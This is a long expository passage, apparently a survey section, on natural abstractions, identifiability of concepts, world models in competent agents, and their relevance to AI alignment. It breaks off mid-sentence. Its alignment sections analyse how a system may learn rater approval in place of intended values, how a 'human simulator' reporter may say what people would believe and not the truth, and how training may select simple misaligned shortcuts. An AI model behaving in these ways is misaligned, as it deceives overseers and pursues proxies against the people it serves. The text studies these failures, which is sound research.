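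Even if learners favour natural latents, there may be too many to choose from. Adragna points out that "dog" may be natural over a collection of dogs, but every subset, such as grey dogs with three legs, has its own natural latent. A collection of only 20 dogs has more than a million subsets. Wentworth and Lorell answer a similar objection by saying that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others. This favours "dog" over "grey three-legged dog", but it is a rule of thumb about which concepts matter, and the theorems do not include it.

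The theorems also leave open how to divide the information within a latent. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a gear rotating at speed $\omega$ with temperature $T$. One learner could track $\omega$ and $T$, and another could track two different weighted sums of them. If every part of the gear reveals both quantities, the natural latent is the pair, and the two learners' versions contain the same information. Condensation does not separate speed from temperature either, because it combines latents with the same scope into one. To separate them, it would need observations that depend on only one of the quantities, such as the temperature of a stationary object nearby.

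Both theories also ignore the cost of computation, so a translation that exists mathematically may take far too long to find or carry out.

Neither theory is about values. The theorems apply to variables that account for what different parts of the world have in common, and people may care about things that do not fit this description. For instance, whether an act was harmful may depend on one person's experience, which leaves few traces elsewhere. People can also agree on every prediction about an act and still disagree about whether it was wrong. A guarantee that two learners share the concepts they need for prediction would not settle that disagreement, although it would help them describe it in the same terms.

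## Convergence of learned world models under limited data and computation

The theorems about natural latents and condensation start from a probability distribution and show which variables different learners would find in it. Other theorems start from a learner that already predicts well or acts competently, and show what its model of the world must contain. Most of them also assume unlimited data and computing time, which no real learner has.

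### The smallest predictive model

Suppose a machine prints a series of 0s and 1s. After a 1 it always prints 0, and after a 0 it prints 0 or 1 with equal probability. It can produce 144 different sequences of ten digits, but only the last digit helps predict the next ones. Two histories belong to the same predictive state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, so the 144 sequences fall into two predictive states.

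An ε-machine, introduced by James Crutchfield and Karl Young in 1989, is a model with exactly one state for each predictive state. If the learner can act, the model is called an ε-transducer, and two histories share a predictive state only if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every possible series of future actions. An ε-transducer resembles the smallest deterministic automaton that L* finds.

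In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) looked for the most efficient simulated environments for testing AI systems. They call a model predictive if its current state gives no information about the future beyond what past actions and observations already give. They proved that merging all states that behave alike turns every predictive model of a system into the same ε-transducer. Two learners with perfect predictive models of the same system could therefore simplify them to the same states, apart from the names, whatever hidden variables they started with.

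This would reconcile Alice and Bob, who agree on how often animals bark and wag their tails, although only Alice has the concept "dog". After a bark, both are in a predictive state where the animal wags with probability 0.82, but that state does not contain the concept "dog". A predictive state also summarizes everything in the past that matters for the future, so it describes the whole system at once, and the theorem does not determine how to divide it into concepts.

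Models that are not predictive contain facts that no history reveals, and models that make the same predictions can differ freely in these facts. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes a system that prints a dollar sign and then either 0 forever or 1 forever, with equal probability. One model tosses a coin at the start and keeps printing the result. Another tosses two coins, and the learner's second action determines which result it keeps printing. The two models make the same predictions. But if the two coins differ, the second model is in a state that leads to 0 after one action and to 1 after the other, and the first model has no such state. Cifuentes proved that no single model of this system approximates the structure of all the others, even with any error tolerance below the maximum.

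### When predictions differ slightly

Real learners never make exactly the same predictions, so Cifuentes also asked whether the smallest models stay similar when behaviour differs slightly. Linear models do; these represent a system's state as a vector and calculate predictions with matrices, and may use negative "probabilities" in intermediate steps. If a system has a linear model with finitely many dimensions, the smallest linear model of any sufficiently similar system maps onto the original system's smallest linear model, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. The constant of proportionality depends on the system.

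However, the smallest linear model is unique only up to a change of coordinates, so one learner's coordinates could be weighted sums of another's, as in the gear example. Like Eisenstat's theorem about condensations, this result does not match individual concepts between learners. Rosas and colleagues also point out that negative probabilities make such models hard to interpret.

Predictive models are less stable. Cifuentes constructed a sequence of systems whose behaviour differs from a target system's by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Yet any map from their ε-transducers to the target's has an error of at least 1/2, because an ε-transducer has a state for every kind of future that can arise, however rare the history that leads to it. If two learners disagree completely about what follows a one-in-a-billion event, their overall predictions are almost the same, but their models contain different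 states.

The ε-transducers do stay close under a stricter measure, which compares the learners' predictions after every possible history, however unlikely. The largest difference between their predictions must be less than half the gap between the two most similar predictive states. In one of Cifuentes's examples this gap is 1/6, so the predictions must differ by less than 1/12. Two learners with plenty of data about common situations could easily fail this test, because neither has seen the rare ones.

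In experiments, researchers have found predictive states in the internal activity of transformers. According to Cifuentes, nobody has yet found minimal linear models there, although they seem a more natural fit for networks that compute with vectors.

### Which data pin down single concepts

To match single concepts, learners need identifiability, which means that the data determine a model's hidden variables up to stated ambiguities such as relabelling. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone cannot separate, or "disentangle", hidden variables that are independent of one another. Suppose the size and hue of objects are independent and both follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. Then

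$$\frac{\text{size}+\text{hue}}{\sqrt2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\text{size}-\text{hue}}{\sqrt2}$$

are also independent and follow that same curve. A learner that uses these two mixtures as its concepts fits the data exactly as well as one that uses size and hue. Other continuous distributions don't avoid the problem, because a learner can stretch each variable into a bell curve, mix them, and then reverse the stretching. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out the well-separated ones without labels.

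More varied data can help a learner distinguish hue and size from mixtures of the two. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, treat a concept as a direction in a hidden space, and an object's position along that direction as its value for the concept. The learner gets one general dataset and several filtered ones, such as pictures that someone selected because they looked dark red. Filtering by hue leaves the distribution of sizes unchanged, but it changes the distributions of both mixtures and makes the mixtures correlated. A learner can detect this by comparing the filtered data with the general data.

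Rajendran and colleagues proved that $n+2$ datasets are typically enough to identify $n$ concepts, up to their order, scale and zero point. Seven datasets would therefore typically be enough for five concepts, even in a hidden space with 1,000 dimensions, whereas earlier methods that recover the whole space would need about 1,000. For any two concepts, at least one dataset must be filtered in a way that depends on one but not the other. In tests on artificial data with two to four concepts, the recovered values explained at least 94% of the variation in the true ones.

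The learner doesn't have to know which concepts produced which dataset, but someone who had those concepts must have selected the data. The theorem therefore better explains how a learner acquires other people's concepts than how it would find them on its own.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) drops the assumption that concepts are directions. Its learner compares classes of things, as a child might compare sharks with turtles. In the paper's example, both animals live in the ocean, but sharks are sleek predators and turtles have shells. Comparing the two classes separates what is unique to sharks from everything that turtles have. "Predator" and "sleek" may still be mixed up, and separating them takes another class, such as predators that aren't sleek.

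If the classes are diverse enough, the learner can identify every concept that varies between them, up to relabelling and a change of scale for each concept. The concepts must be independent within each class, and the learner must favour models with few links between classes and concepts. Zheng and colleagues also assume that the learned model fits the data perfectly, which in general requires unlimited examples.

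### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Even when people name the concepts a system should use, training it on a task may not determine what each concept comes to represent. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) describe a self-driving car with a built-in rule that it must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A neural network learns to detect both, but its training data only label whether the car should have stopped. The network can get every decision right even if its "red light" detector also responds to pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

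There are four situations, depending on whether a pedestrian is present and whether the light is red, and the car must stop in three of them. The network can report any of these three correctly or as either of the other two without changing the decision. That makes $3^3 = 27$ ways to get every decision right, of which one reports every situation correctly and the other 26 are shortcuts.

The mistake becomes dangerous if the rule changes to let the car proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians. A car that reports pedestrians as red lights would then drive on with someone in the road.

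Training on a second task can help. If the training data also include emergencies, in which the car must stop for pedestrians and otherwise go, only four of the 27 ways still give perfect decisions. All four identify pedestrians correctly. They can be wrong about the light only when a pedestrian is present, and then the light doesn't affect the correct decision in either task. A learner with enough different tasks may therefore need the right concept even if nobody labels it, but only to the extent that the tasks depend on it.

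### What competent agents must encode

Jonathan Richens and co-authors proved two theorems about agents that succeed at a very wide range of tasks. They measure competence by regret, the gap between an agent's performance and that of the best possible agent.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes a single decision after someone has changed the environment in a known way, for instance by fixing the value of a variable. If the agent's regret is small after every such change and every random mixture of changes, then in almost all environments its decisions determine an approximate causal model. The model's error shrinks in proportion to the regret.

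For example, suppose an agent takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. We tell it that we will make it rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent starts taking the umbrella at $q = 0.375$, it acts as if the natural chance of rain is 0.2, because $0.375 + 0.625 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. If the switching point moves when we also lower the air pressure, the agent acts as if pressure affects rain.

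The recovered model covers only variables that influence the agent's utility, so agents with different goals may have to model different parts of the world. Richens and Everitt also take the list of variables as given, and their theorem does not apply if the agent's decision affects its utility by changing the environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that act over many steps. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe, and the goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. An algorithm that sees only the agent's policy can then estimate the probability $P$ of any transition between states, with an error of at most

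$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The algorithm gives the agent either-or goals, such as having to commit to a transition happening either at most $k$ times in a series of attempts or more than $k$ times. The value of $k$ at which the agent changes its choice reveals $P$.

With $P = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.06 for goals with 101 steps and 0.006 for goals with 10,001 steps. For a rare transition with $P = 0.001$, the bound at 101 steps is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. A competent agent may therefore know little about rare events, and these events can make the ε-transducers of two similar learners differ. Even an optimal policy gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities if the agent pursues only the immediate outcomes of its actions.

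In these theorems, saying that an agent "encodes" a world model means only that someone could calculate the model by querying the agent's policy with enough different goals or changes. The agent need not store the probabilities or have internal variables that correspond to them. A look-up table with the right action for every history and goal would also encode a world model in this sense. The states in the model come from the researchers' description of the environment, not from the agent.

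The theorems therefore imply that competent agents act on roughly the same predictions, at least where those predictions matter to their goals. This helps justify the natural latent theorems' assumption that the two agents predict alike, but it does not show that the agents divide the world into the same concepts.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the environment. If every state looks the same to the agent, however, the best policy does not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that an agent with low average regret must have a world model, and that agents that see only part of their environment need a memory that works like a predictive state.

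*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the earlier theorems assume the agent is told which task or environment it faces, and that they recover its world model by varying what it is told. The paper studies agents that observe only their own experience, so anything they know about the environment must be in their memory. Together with Nayebi's result, this brings the claim that agents "encode" a world model closer to a claim about what is inside the agent.

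### A shared concept that a limited learner cannot find

All of these theorems are about what the data or a policy determines, which may be very different from what a learner can work out in a reasonable time. An invented example shows this using the toy version of RSA from earlier, where encrypting means cubing a number and keeping the remainder after division by 55. The sender encrypts the bit 1 by encrypting a random odd number below 55, and the bit 0 by encrypting a random even one. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two separate encryptions of the same random bit. If the bit is 1 and the sender picks 3 and 7, then $X_1 = 27$ and $X_2 = 13$.

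The bit exactly meets both conditions for a natural latent. It is redundant because each encrypted number comes from only one original number, which is either odd or even. It mediates because the sender picks the two numbers independently once the bit is fixed.

With 55, a learner can list all the cases, but real keys use numbers with hundreds of digits. If RSA is secure, a polynomial-time learner without the secret key cannot tell that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are related when the keys are this large. If it could, it could also read other people's encrypted bits by encrypting a 1 itself and checking whether the two results are related. Extra examples don't help, because the learner can already make its own.

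The best model this learner can find treats the two parts as independent, so the learner has no reason to posit a hidden bit. A learner with the key sees that the parts always agree. Both learners have seen the same data, but only the one with the key has the concept. This does not contradict the translatability theorem, because the learners no longer make the same predictions.

If someone told the first learner about the bit, it could generate realistic pairs by picking a bit and encrypting it twice. But it still could not work out the bit in any pair it observed, so it would have the concept without being able to apply it.

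Few everyday concepts are likely to be as hard to find as information hidden by a cipher, because they are not deliberately hidden. But the same problem can occur without a cipher, as with noisy parity and with hierarchies whose lower levels are uncorrelated with the label.

### Measuring what a limited learner can use

Definitions based on shortest programs do not solve this problem. In *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, Hu (2025) treats concepts as pieces of information that, together with an agent's experience, form a set in which a short program can recover any member from the rest. Hu calls such a set a determination. Good ways of splitting up experience have little excess information, the number of extra bits needed to describe the parts separately instead of together.

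These definitions set no limit on running time. A short program can recover a long encrypted message by trying every possible key, so a message that nobody can read in practice counts as fully recoverable. There is also no general algorithm for computing the length of the shortest program.

Excess information can also favour contrived concepts. In a long record of Alice and Bob's animals, describing "barks" and "wags" separately takes 0.32 extra bits per animal because the two overlap. Describing "barks" and "consistent" (the animal does both or neither) separately takes no extra bits because they are independent, so by this measure alone "consistent" is a better concept than "wags".

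V-information, which Yilun Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, counts only the information that a given family $V$ of predictors can use:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

$H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise about $Y$, in bits, that any predictor in $V$ can achieve given $X$, and $H_V(Y)$ is the same without $X$. In the encryption example, $X_1$ contains one bit of ordinary information about the hidden bit. Its V-information is also one bit for predictors that have the key, but practically zero for polynomial-time predictors that don't. Unlike ordinary information, V-information can therefore increase when someone processes the data, for instance by decrypting it.

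Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what a limited learner finds in data into structure and noise. Among all programs $P$ that run within a time limit, they choose the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

which is the length of the program plus the average number of bits needed to describe the data with its help. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, and the other term is its time-bounded entropy.

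The program must calculate the probability of any given data as well as generate samples. This rules out "pick a bit and encrypt it twice" as a model of the encrypted pairs, because calculating a pair's probability would require checking whether both parts encrypt the same bit.

A pseudorandom generator might stretch 128 random bits into a million. For an observer with unlimited time, the output has only 128 bits of entropy. Finzi and colleagues proved that if the generator is secure, a polynomial-time observer finds almost no structure in the output and almost the maximum amount of noise, which here is about a million bits.

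A time limit can also give a learner more concepts to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine how a grid of cells changes, and a learner with unlimited time could predict everything by applying them. Finzi and colleagues argue that a limited learner would learn about the kinds of objects that emerge, such as "gliders", which move across the grid. So some concepts may be useful only because learners are limited, and learners with very different amounts of computing power may need different concepts.

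Neither measure guarantees convergence. Epiplexity is the amount of structure a learner can extract, and two learners could extract the same amount while representing it with different concepts.

### What a theorem for limited learners would have to state

A convergence theorem for realistic learners would need to limit the cost of both learning and translation. Suppose two learners each see $m$ examples and end up with concepts $A$ and $B$. The theorem would have to provide a translation $t$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the examples,

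$$\Pr\big[t(A(x)) \neq B(x)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

The number of examples, the learners' running time and the time needed to find and apply $t$ should all be polynomial in the size of the problem, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The theorem would also have to specify three conditions:

- **How the learners get their data.** Noisy parity is hard to learn from random examples but easy for an agent that can change one attribute at a time.
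- **Where the error counts.** Learners that agree on ordinary cases may still disagree about rare or new ones.
- **What the learners have in common.** This includes their computing power, their goals, and any knowledge such as a secret key.

Part of the proof for natural latents still holds under these limits. Suppose Alice can quickly calculate her concept from either of two parts of the data, and both calculations always agree. Suppose also that, once Bob's concept is fixed, no quick test can detect any remaining dependence between the parts. If Bob's concept did not determine Alice's, her two calculations would sometimes disagree on parts drawn independently given Bob's concept. Comparing them would then be a quick test for dependence, which contradicts the assumption. Bob's concept must therefore almost always determine Alice's. If Bob can quickly generate an example of the first part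 from his concept, he can translate his concept into Alice's by applying her calculation to that example.

The hidden bit in the encryption example is not a counterexample, because nobody without the key can quickly calculate it from either part. However, the argument assumes that Alice and Bob already have suitable concepts. It does not show that they would find these concepts, or how many examples they would need.

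More complete guarantees exist for some simple worlds, such as the automata that L* learns and the Random Hierarchy Model, but they depend on a helpful teacher or an architecture that matches the world's structure. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for learners with different architectures trained on everyday data.

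## Why shared, learnable concepts matter for alignment

To pursue a goal such as "keep the patients healthy", an AI system needs a variable in its model of the world that tracks health, because nobody can write "healthy" as a formula over pixels or molecules. Training then has to connect the system's behaviour to that variable instead of a similar one. Without a convergence theorem for realistic learners, developers cannot assume that the variable exists, and even if it does, training may select a different one.

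### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth asks what a human goal refers to outside the mind of the person who holds it. People care about latent variables in their models of the world, which are things they infer and never observe directly, such as whether someone else is happy. They care about the true values of these variables, not just their estimates. Someone may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be happy, even if they will never find out.

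Suppose an AI system tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. If one world contains a genocide in a remote country and the pictures don't show it, the person ranks that world as highly as one without a genocide. If mass graves appear only in pictures of news reports, the system may conclude that the person wants genocides kept out of the news. Asking the person to rank the system's actions instead does not solve the problem, because people cannot foresee all the consequences. Some actions may not even fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one.

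To do better, the system must find out what in its own model, or in the world, corresponds to the latent variables in the person's model. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. Sometimes it has no solution, for example if a person wants ghosts to be happy. A system that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions about the world, but the goal has no meaning in a more accurate model.

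In other cases, the system has the information but not in a usable form. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the facts about its trees, but it has no variable for "tree". Someone who wanted the system to protect trees would still have to specify which arrangements of molecules count as trees. The translatability theorem for natural latents solves only part of this problem, because it gives no practical way to compute the translation.

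### What a shared concept saves

The finite-class bound gives a rough idea of how much a shared concept helps. Suppose the system already has 1,000 concepts, one of which is the intended one. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the number of labelled examples needed to choose among them is

$$\frac{\ln 1000 + \ln 20}{0.05} \approx 200.$$

If the system has to learn a concept of 100,000 bits from scratch, $100{,}000\ln 2$ replaces $\ln 1000$, and the number of examples needed rises to about 1.4 million. A goal that requires ten of the 1,000 existing concepts to hold at once needs only about 1,140. The system still has to learn those concepts at some point, but it can do so from unlabelled data, which is much cheaper than human judgements.

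This guarantee assumes that the intended concept is among the 1,000 and that the labels are correct. It also covers only the distribution that supplied the examples. Suppose "the patient is well" and "the patient reports feeling well" differ in one in 10,000 cases from that distribution. A sample of 200 cases has a 2% chance of including such a case. A learner that outputs the second concept has an error of 0.01%, far below the permitted 5%. But once the system can influence what patients report, the two concepts may often differ.

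A random sample would need about 30,000 examples to have a 95% chance of including one that separates the two concepts. A teacher who knows about the difference can include such an example deliberately. A shared concept therefore saves the most work when people can anticipate which other concepts the system might confuse with it.

### Alignment by default

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the right concepts are more likely to be available. According to AISafety.info, there may then be no fundamental barrier to understanding the internal workings of even a superintelligent system, and perhaps none to editing its goals. Developers would look for a concept such as "human" or "niceness" inside the system and build a goal from it. Activation steering, an existing technique, works in a similar way, by changing a model's internal activity along a direction that represents a concept.

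*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) describes how this could happen without any special technique. A system first learns to predict unlabelled data. Because it can't track every molecule, it summarises the world with natural abstractions, including a simple representation of human values. Developers then train it on feedback about what people want. Using this representation is an easy way to do well on the feedback, so training connects the system's behaviour to it.

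Wentworth argues that human values could be a natural abstraction even though evolution produced them as a collection of rules that happened to help people reproduce. He compares them to trees, which are also complicated products of evolution. "Tree" is a natural abstraction because examining one tree tells us a lot about others. "Human" is natural for the same reason, and people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Wentworth estimated a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would learn a simple representation of human values.

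Wentworth thought the second step was less likely. Feedback is always an imperfect record of what people value, so a system can do even better in training by learning how people produce the feedback, including their mistakes. He hoped that the data could be good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to work out how people produced them, though he warned that no such data may exist. He gave this step a 10–20% chance if the first succeeds, and the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term.

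The description-length formula for which concept a network adopts shows how such a window could arise. Suppose raters make mistakes on 1% of examples, always for predictable reasons, such as preferring confident answers. The intended value takes 10 bits to select from about 1,000 existing concepts. It also costs 0.08 extra bits per example because it does not predict the mistakes. These invented figures give the following totals:

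| Concept | Bits to specify | Total with 10,000 examples | Total with 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended value | 10 | about 820 | about 81,000 |
| A model of the raters, built from scratch | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| An existing concept of what raters approve | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the system has to build its own model of the raters, the intended value has the shortest total description up to about 124,000 examples. If the system already has a concept of what raters approve, that concept has the shortest total description as soon as the examples include predictable rater mistakes.

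This is a serious objection to alignment by default, because people's approval is also useful for predicting what they do. Human text contains many descriptions of what people praise, reward and believe. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives no reason to expect a system trained on this text to learn "good for people" without also learning "what people call good". If it learns both, a simplicity bias may not favour the intended concept.

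Raters' mistakes favour the concept of approval only when they are predictable, since neither concept can predict random ones. Developers can therefore look for consistent errors and correct the labels, or add cases in which raters first approved of something and later found out it was harmful. Both methods require someone to eventually discover that the raters were wrong.

### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

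A 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center describes the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI system to report information it has when people cannot discover the truth themselves. In the report's main example, a system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show after each possible action. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's model may include the theft even though the video it predicts looks normal.

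Suppose developers train a "reporter" to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" from the system's internal activity. They can label only cases they understand, and at least two reporters give the right answer in all of these:

- A direct translator finds the variable that represents the diamond in the system's model and reports its value.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

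The two reporters give different answers only when something has fooled the person. If the training data accidentally contain such cases, the labels for those cases are wrong and favour the human simulator.

Whether a simplicity bias helps depends on the system's concepts. The direct translator can be very short if the system has a variable much like the human concept of a diamond. But if the system represents the world in an unfamiliar way, the translator must specify which of the system's states count as a diamond being present. That specification could be longer than a model of the person, which need not get longer as the system's concepts become stranger. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, a simplicity bias is therefore more likely to select the translator.

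A penalty on computing time might also help, because simulating a person's reasoning may take longer than reading a variable. But the system may already simulate people for other purposes, in which case using the simulator would also take little extra computing time. Staged thefts can rule out simulators of poorly informed people, but not a simulator of the best-informed person who labelled the data, which would still fail whenever that person is fooled.

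### Values may be less natural than objects

Values are a harder case than objects such as diamonds. AISafety.info considers it unlikely that any specific conception of value, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is a natural abstraction. People in different cultures observe much the same trees but disagree about duty, honour and fairness. A learner that studied all these cultures could represent each one's values accurately without having any reason to treat one set as correct.

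However, even if people's values are not natural concepts, the things they are about may be. "Person", "injury" and "death" summarise a lot about the world, and many moral views depend on them. A system that already has these concepts needs to learn only how they fit into a particular set of values. A rule written with these concepts can be much shorter than one written in more basic terms, so the system can learn it from far fewer examples.

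Values may also have a structure that makes them easier to learn. People care about far more than their behaviour can reveal, so an AI system must infer most of their values from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* calls this the value generalization problem and argues that the structure of human values can help solve it. For instance, if someone values their health and believes that exercise improves it, a system can infer that they have a reason to value exercise without seeing them exercise. A system can infer values that serve other values in this way, but it still has to learn the most basic ones from the data.

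### When training prefers a simpler solution

Even perfect labels may not be enough to align a model. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that training can produce a simple, misaligned solution instead of a more accurate, aligned one. Human values involve many rules, exceptions and subtle distinctions, so a shortcut that works on most training examples may be much simpler than the intended behaviour.

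Their argument uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning that applies to models such as neural networks. The theory measures the complexity of a solution by its local learning coefficient $\lambda$. In ordinary statistical models, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks it can be much smaller, because many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. For $n$ examples, a solution with average loss $\ell$ has a total cost of about

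$$n\ell + \lambda\ln n,$$

and the Bayesian posterior favours the solution with the lowest cost. If the simple solution's loss is higher by $\Delta\ell$ and its complexity is lower by $\Delta\lambda$, the posterior prefers it as long as

$$\frac{n}{\ln n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}.$$

With $\Delta\lambda = 50$ and $\Delta\ell = 0.01$, the simple solution wins up to about 54,500 examples. If the two solutions behave differently only in very rare situations, $\Delta\ell$ could be as small as 0.000001, and the simple solution would win up to about a billion examples. A shortcut is therefore hardest to remove when it fails only in rare cases, even if those cases are the most dangerous.

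Networks learn by gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference, so the formula is only a guide, though some evidence suggests it is a useful one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liam Carroll and others in which transformers first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one with lower loss. In that experiment, however, the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one memorised the training tasks. A preference for simplicity can therefore help alignment when the intended goal is simple in terms of the system's existing concepts, and hurt it when a shortcut is simpler.

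The AI safety researcher Nate Soares raises a related worry, that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". When a system enters a new situation, its wrong beliefs lead to failed predictions, which give it a reason to correct them. A wrong goal causes no such failure, because the system can predict the world perfectly while pursuing it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that further training can easily undo current safety fine-tuning, which suggests that the fine-tuning makes only shallow changes.

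Shared concepts provide a partial reply. If a system's goal refers to the same concept of "injury" that it uses for prediction, learning to predict better will also improve its judgement of what counts as an injury, and the goal will generalise along with its capabilities. In emergent misalignment, narrow training on harmful answers changed behaviour on unrelated questions, which is some evidence that training can attach behaviour to such broad concepts. The effects of training on good behaviour might spread as widely. But this reply works only if the goal refers to injury itself, because a system whose goal refers to reports of injury would become better at preventing the reports.

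### Testing whether human-like representations help

Several experiments have tested whether learners do better when they represent the world as people do. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, began with a theoretical argument. A teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat than like a car?" If the student's sense of similarity differs from the teacher's, some answers will mislead the student. When a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them do, the number of answers needed grows in proportion to

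$$\frac{1}{1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

Disagreement on 10% of the questions almost doubles the number of answers needed, and disagreement on 40% multiplies it by 34. At 50%, no number of answers is enough. Above 50%, learning becomes easier again because the student can reverse every answer. The theory predicts a U-shaped relationship, with the worst learning at medium levels of agreement.

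To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image classifiers with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They also measured how well the classifiers learned new categories from 1 to 80 examples each. Classifiers with either high or low agreement with people learned better than those with moderate agreement, even after accounting for accuracy on their original task. Those with high agreement also performed better on unusual images, such as sketches.

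The success of classifiers with high agreement supports the idea that human-like representations help with learning human categories. The success of classifiers with low agreement fits the theory only if they contradict people more than half the time. Otherwise, they must have good representations of a different kind. Either way, a human-like representation is often sufficient but not necessary for learning from few examples, as Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude.

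Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, applied the idea to moral judgements. Their theory predicts how an error in judging similarity affects what a system learns about right and wrong. Suppose a person has given two harmful actions a score of −2 on a scale from −3 to 3. The two actions have a similarity of 0.5, and a new action has a similarity of 0.75 to each. The predicted score for the new action is

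$$\frac{0.75 \times (-2-2)}{1 + 0.5} = -2.$$

If a robot estimates the new action's similarity to the old ones at only 0.45, it predicts −1.2 and underestimates the harm. An error of the same size in the similarity between the two old actions changes the prediction by at most 0.5. The system's most important task is therefore to recognise which new situations resemble the ones it has feedback on.

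In the main experiment, people scored descriptions of 50 actions. The learners used fixed similarity judgements from different language models. In each of 1,000 rounds, a learner chose one of ten randomly selected actions and received a noisy version of its human score. Learners with more human-like similarity judgements earned higher scores, chose fewer harmful actions while learning and generalised better to new actions. Wynn and colleagues found this pattern for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

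This is more direct evidence about alignment than the image experiments, but people may judge two actions similar partly because both are wrong, so a learner that matches those judgements may already have some of the moral information it is supposed to learn. The learners also could not influence the scores, so the experiment did not test whether they would pursue approval instead of the values behind it.

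These studies mostly compare existing models, which differ in many other ways. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues changed the representations directly in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025. They trained a teacher network to imitate people's similarity judgements, then used it to fine-tune other vision models. The fine-tuned models agreed more with people than the originals did, and on eight classification tasks they generally learned better from one or ten labelled examples per class. This is good evidence that the human-like structure itself helps, at least for vision tasks with categories chosen by people.

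### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Choosing one concept from a list is easy, but people have many values. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, must communicate to agree on $M$ objectives. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, for each objective, their expected values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability above $1-\delta$.

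Nayebi's general lower bound is that, for some objectives and beliefs, any method needs at least on the order of

$$MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits of communication, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. The proof in an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), starts with two agents who each know a different number. The value of the objective depends on the sum of the numbers. If one agent sends $t$ bits about its number, there are only $2^t$ possible messages, and the chance that the agents agree is at most $2\varepsilon\cdot 2^t$. They therefore need

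$$t \ge \log_2\frac{1-\delta}{2\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, this comes to 3.25, so they need at least 4 bits. The proof then multiplies the bound for two agents by the number of objectives and the number of pairs of agents.

Multiplying by the number of pairs is questionable, because many agents can receive the same message. In this example, each agent could broadcast its own number, rounded so that the value of the objective shifts by at most $\varepsilon/2$. All the agents would then agree to within $\varepsilon$, and the total number of bits would grow in proportion to $N$, not $N^2$. The example therefore does not establish the quadratic growth, although another one might. Broadcasting does not undermine the growth with the number of objectives, because each objective in the example depends on separate numbers.

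Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a small set of values for AI systems. But communication that grows in proportion to the number of objectives, $M$, can still be feasible. At 4 bits per objective, two agents would need to exchange 4 million bits, or 500 kilobytes, for a million objectives, which is far less than the data that language models train on. Communication becomes infeasible if the number of objectives grows exponentially with the number of features, for example if there is a separate objective for each of the $2^{100}$ states that 100 yes/no features can describe. Human values are probably more closely related than that. If all the objectives follow from a few basic values by rules the agents already know, the agents need to communicate only about the basic values.

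Other bounds in the paper depend on the number of possible states, $D$. For a class of methods in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, the lower bound becomes

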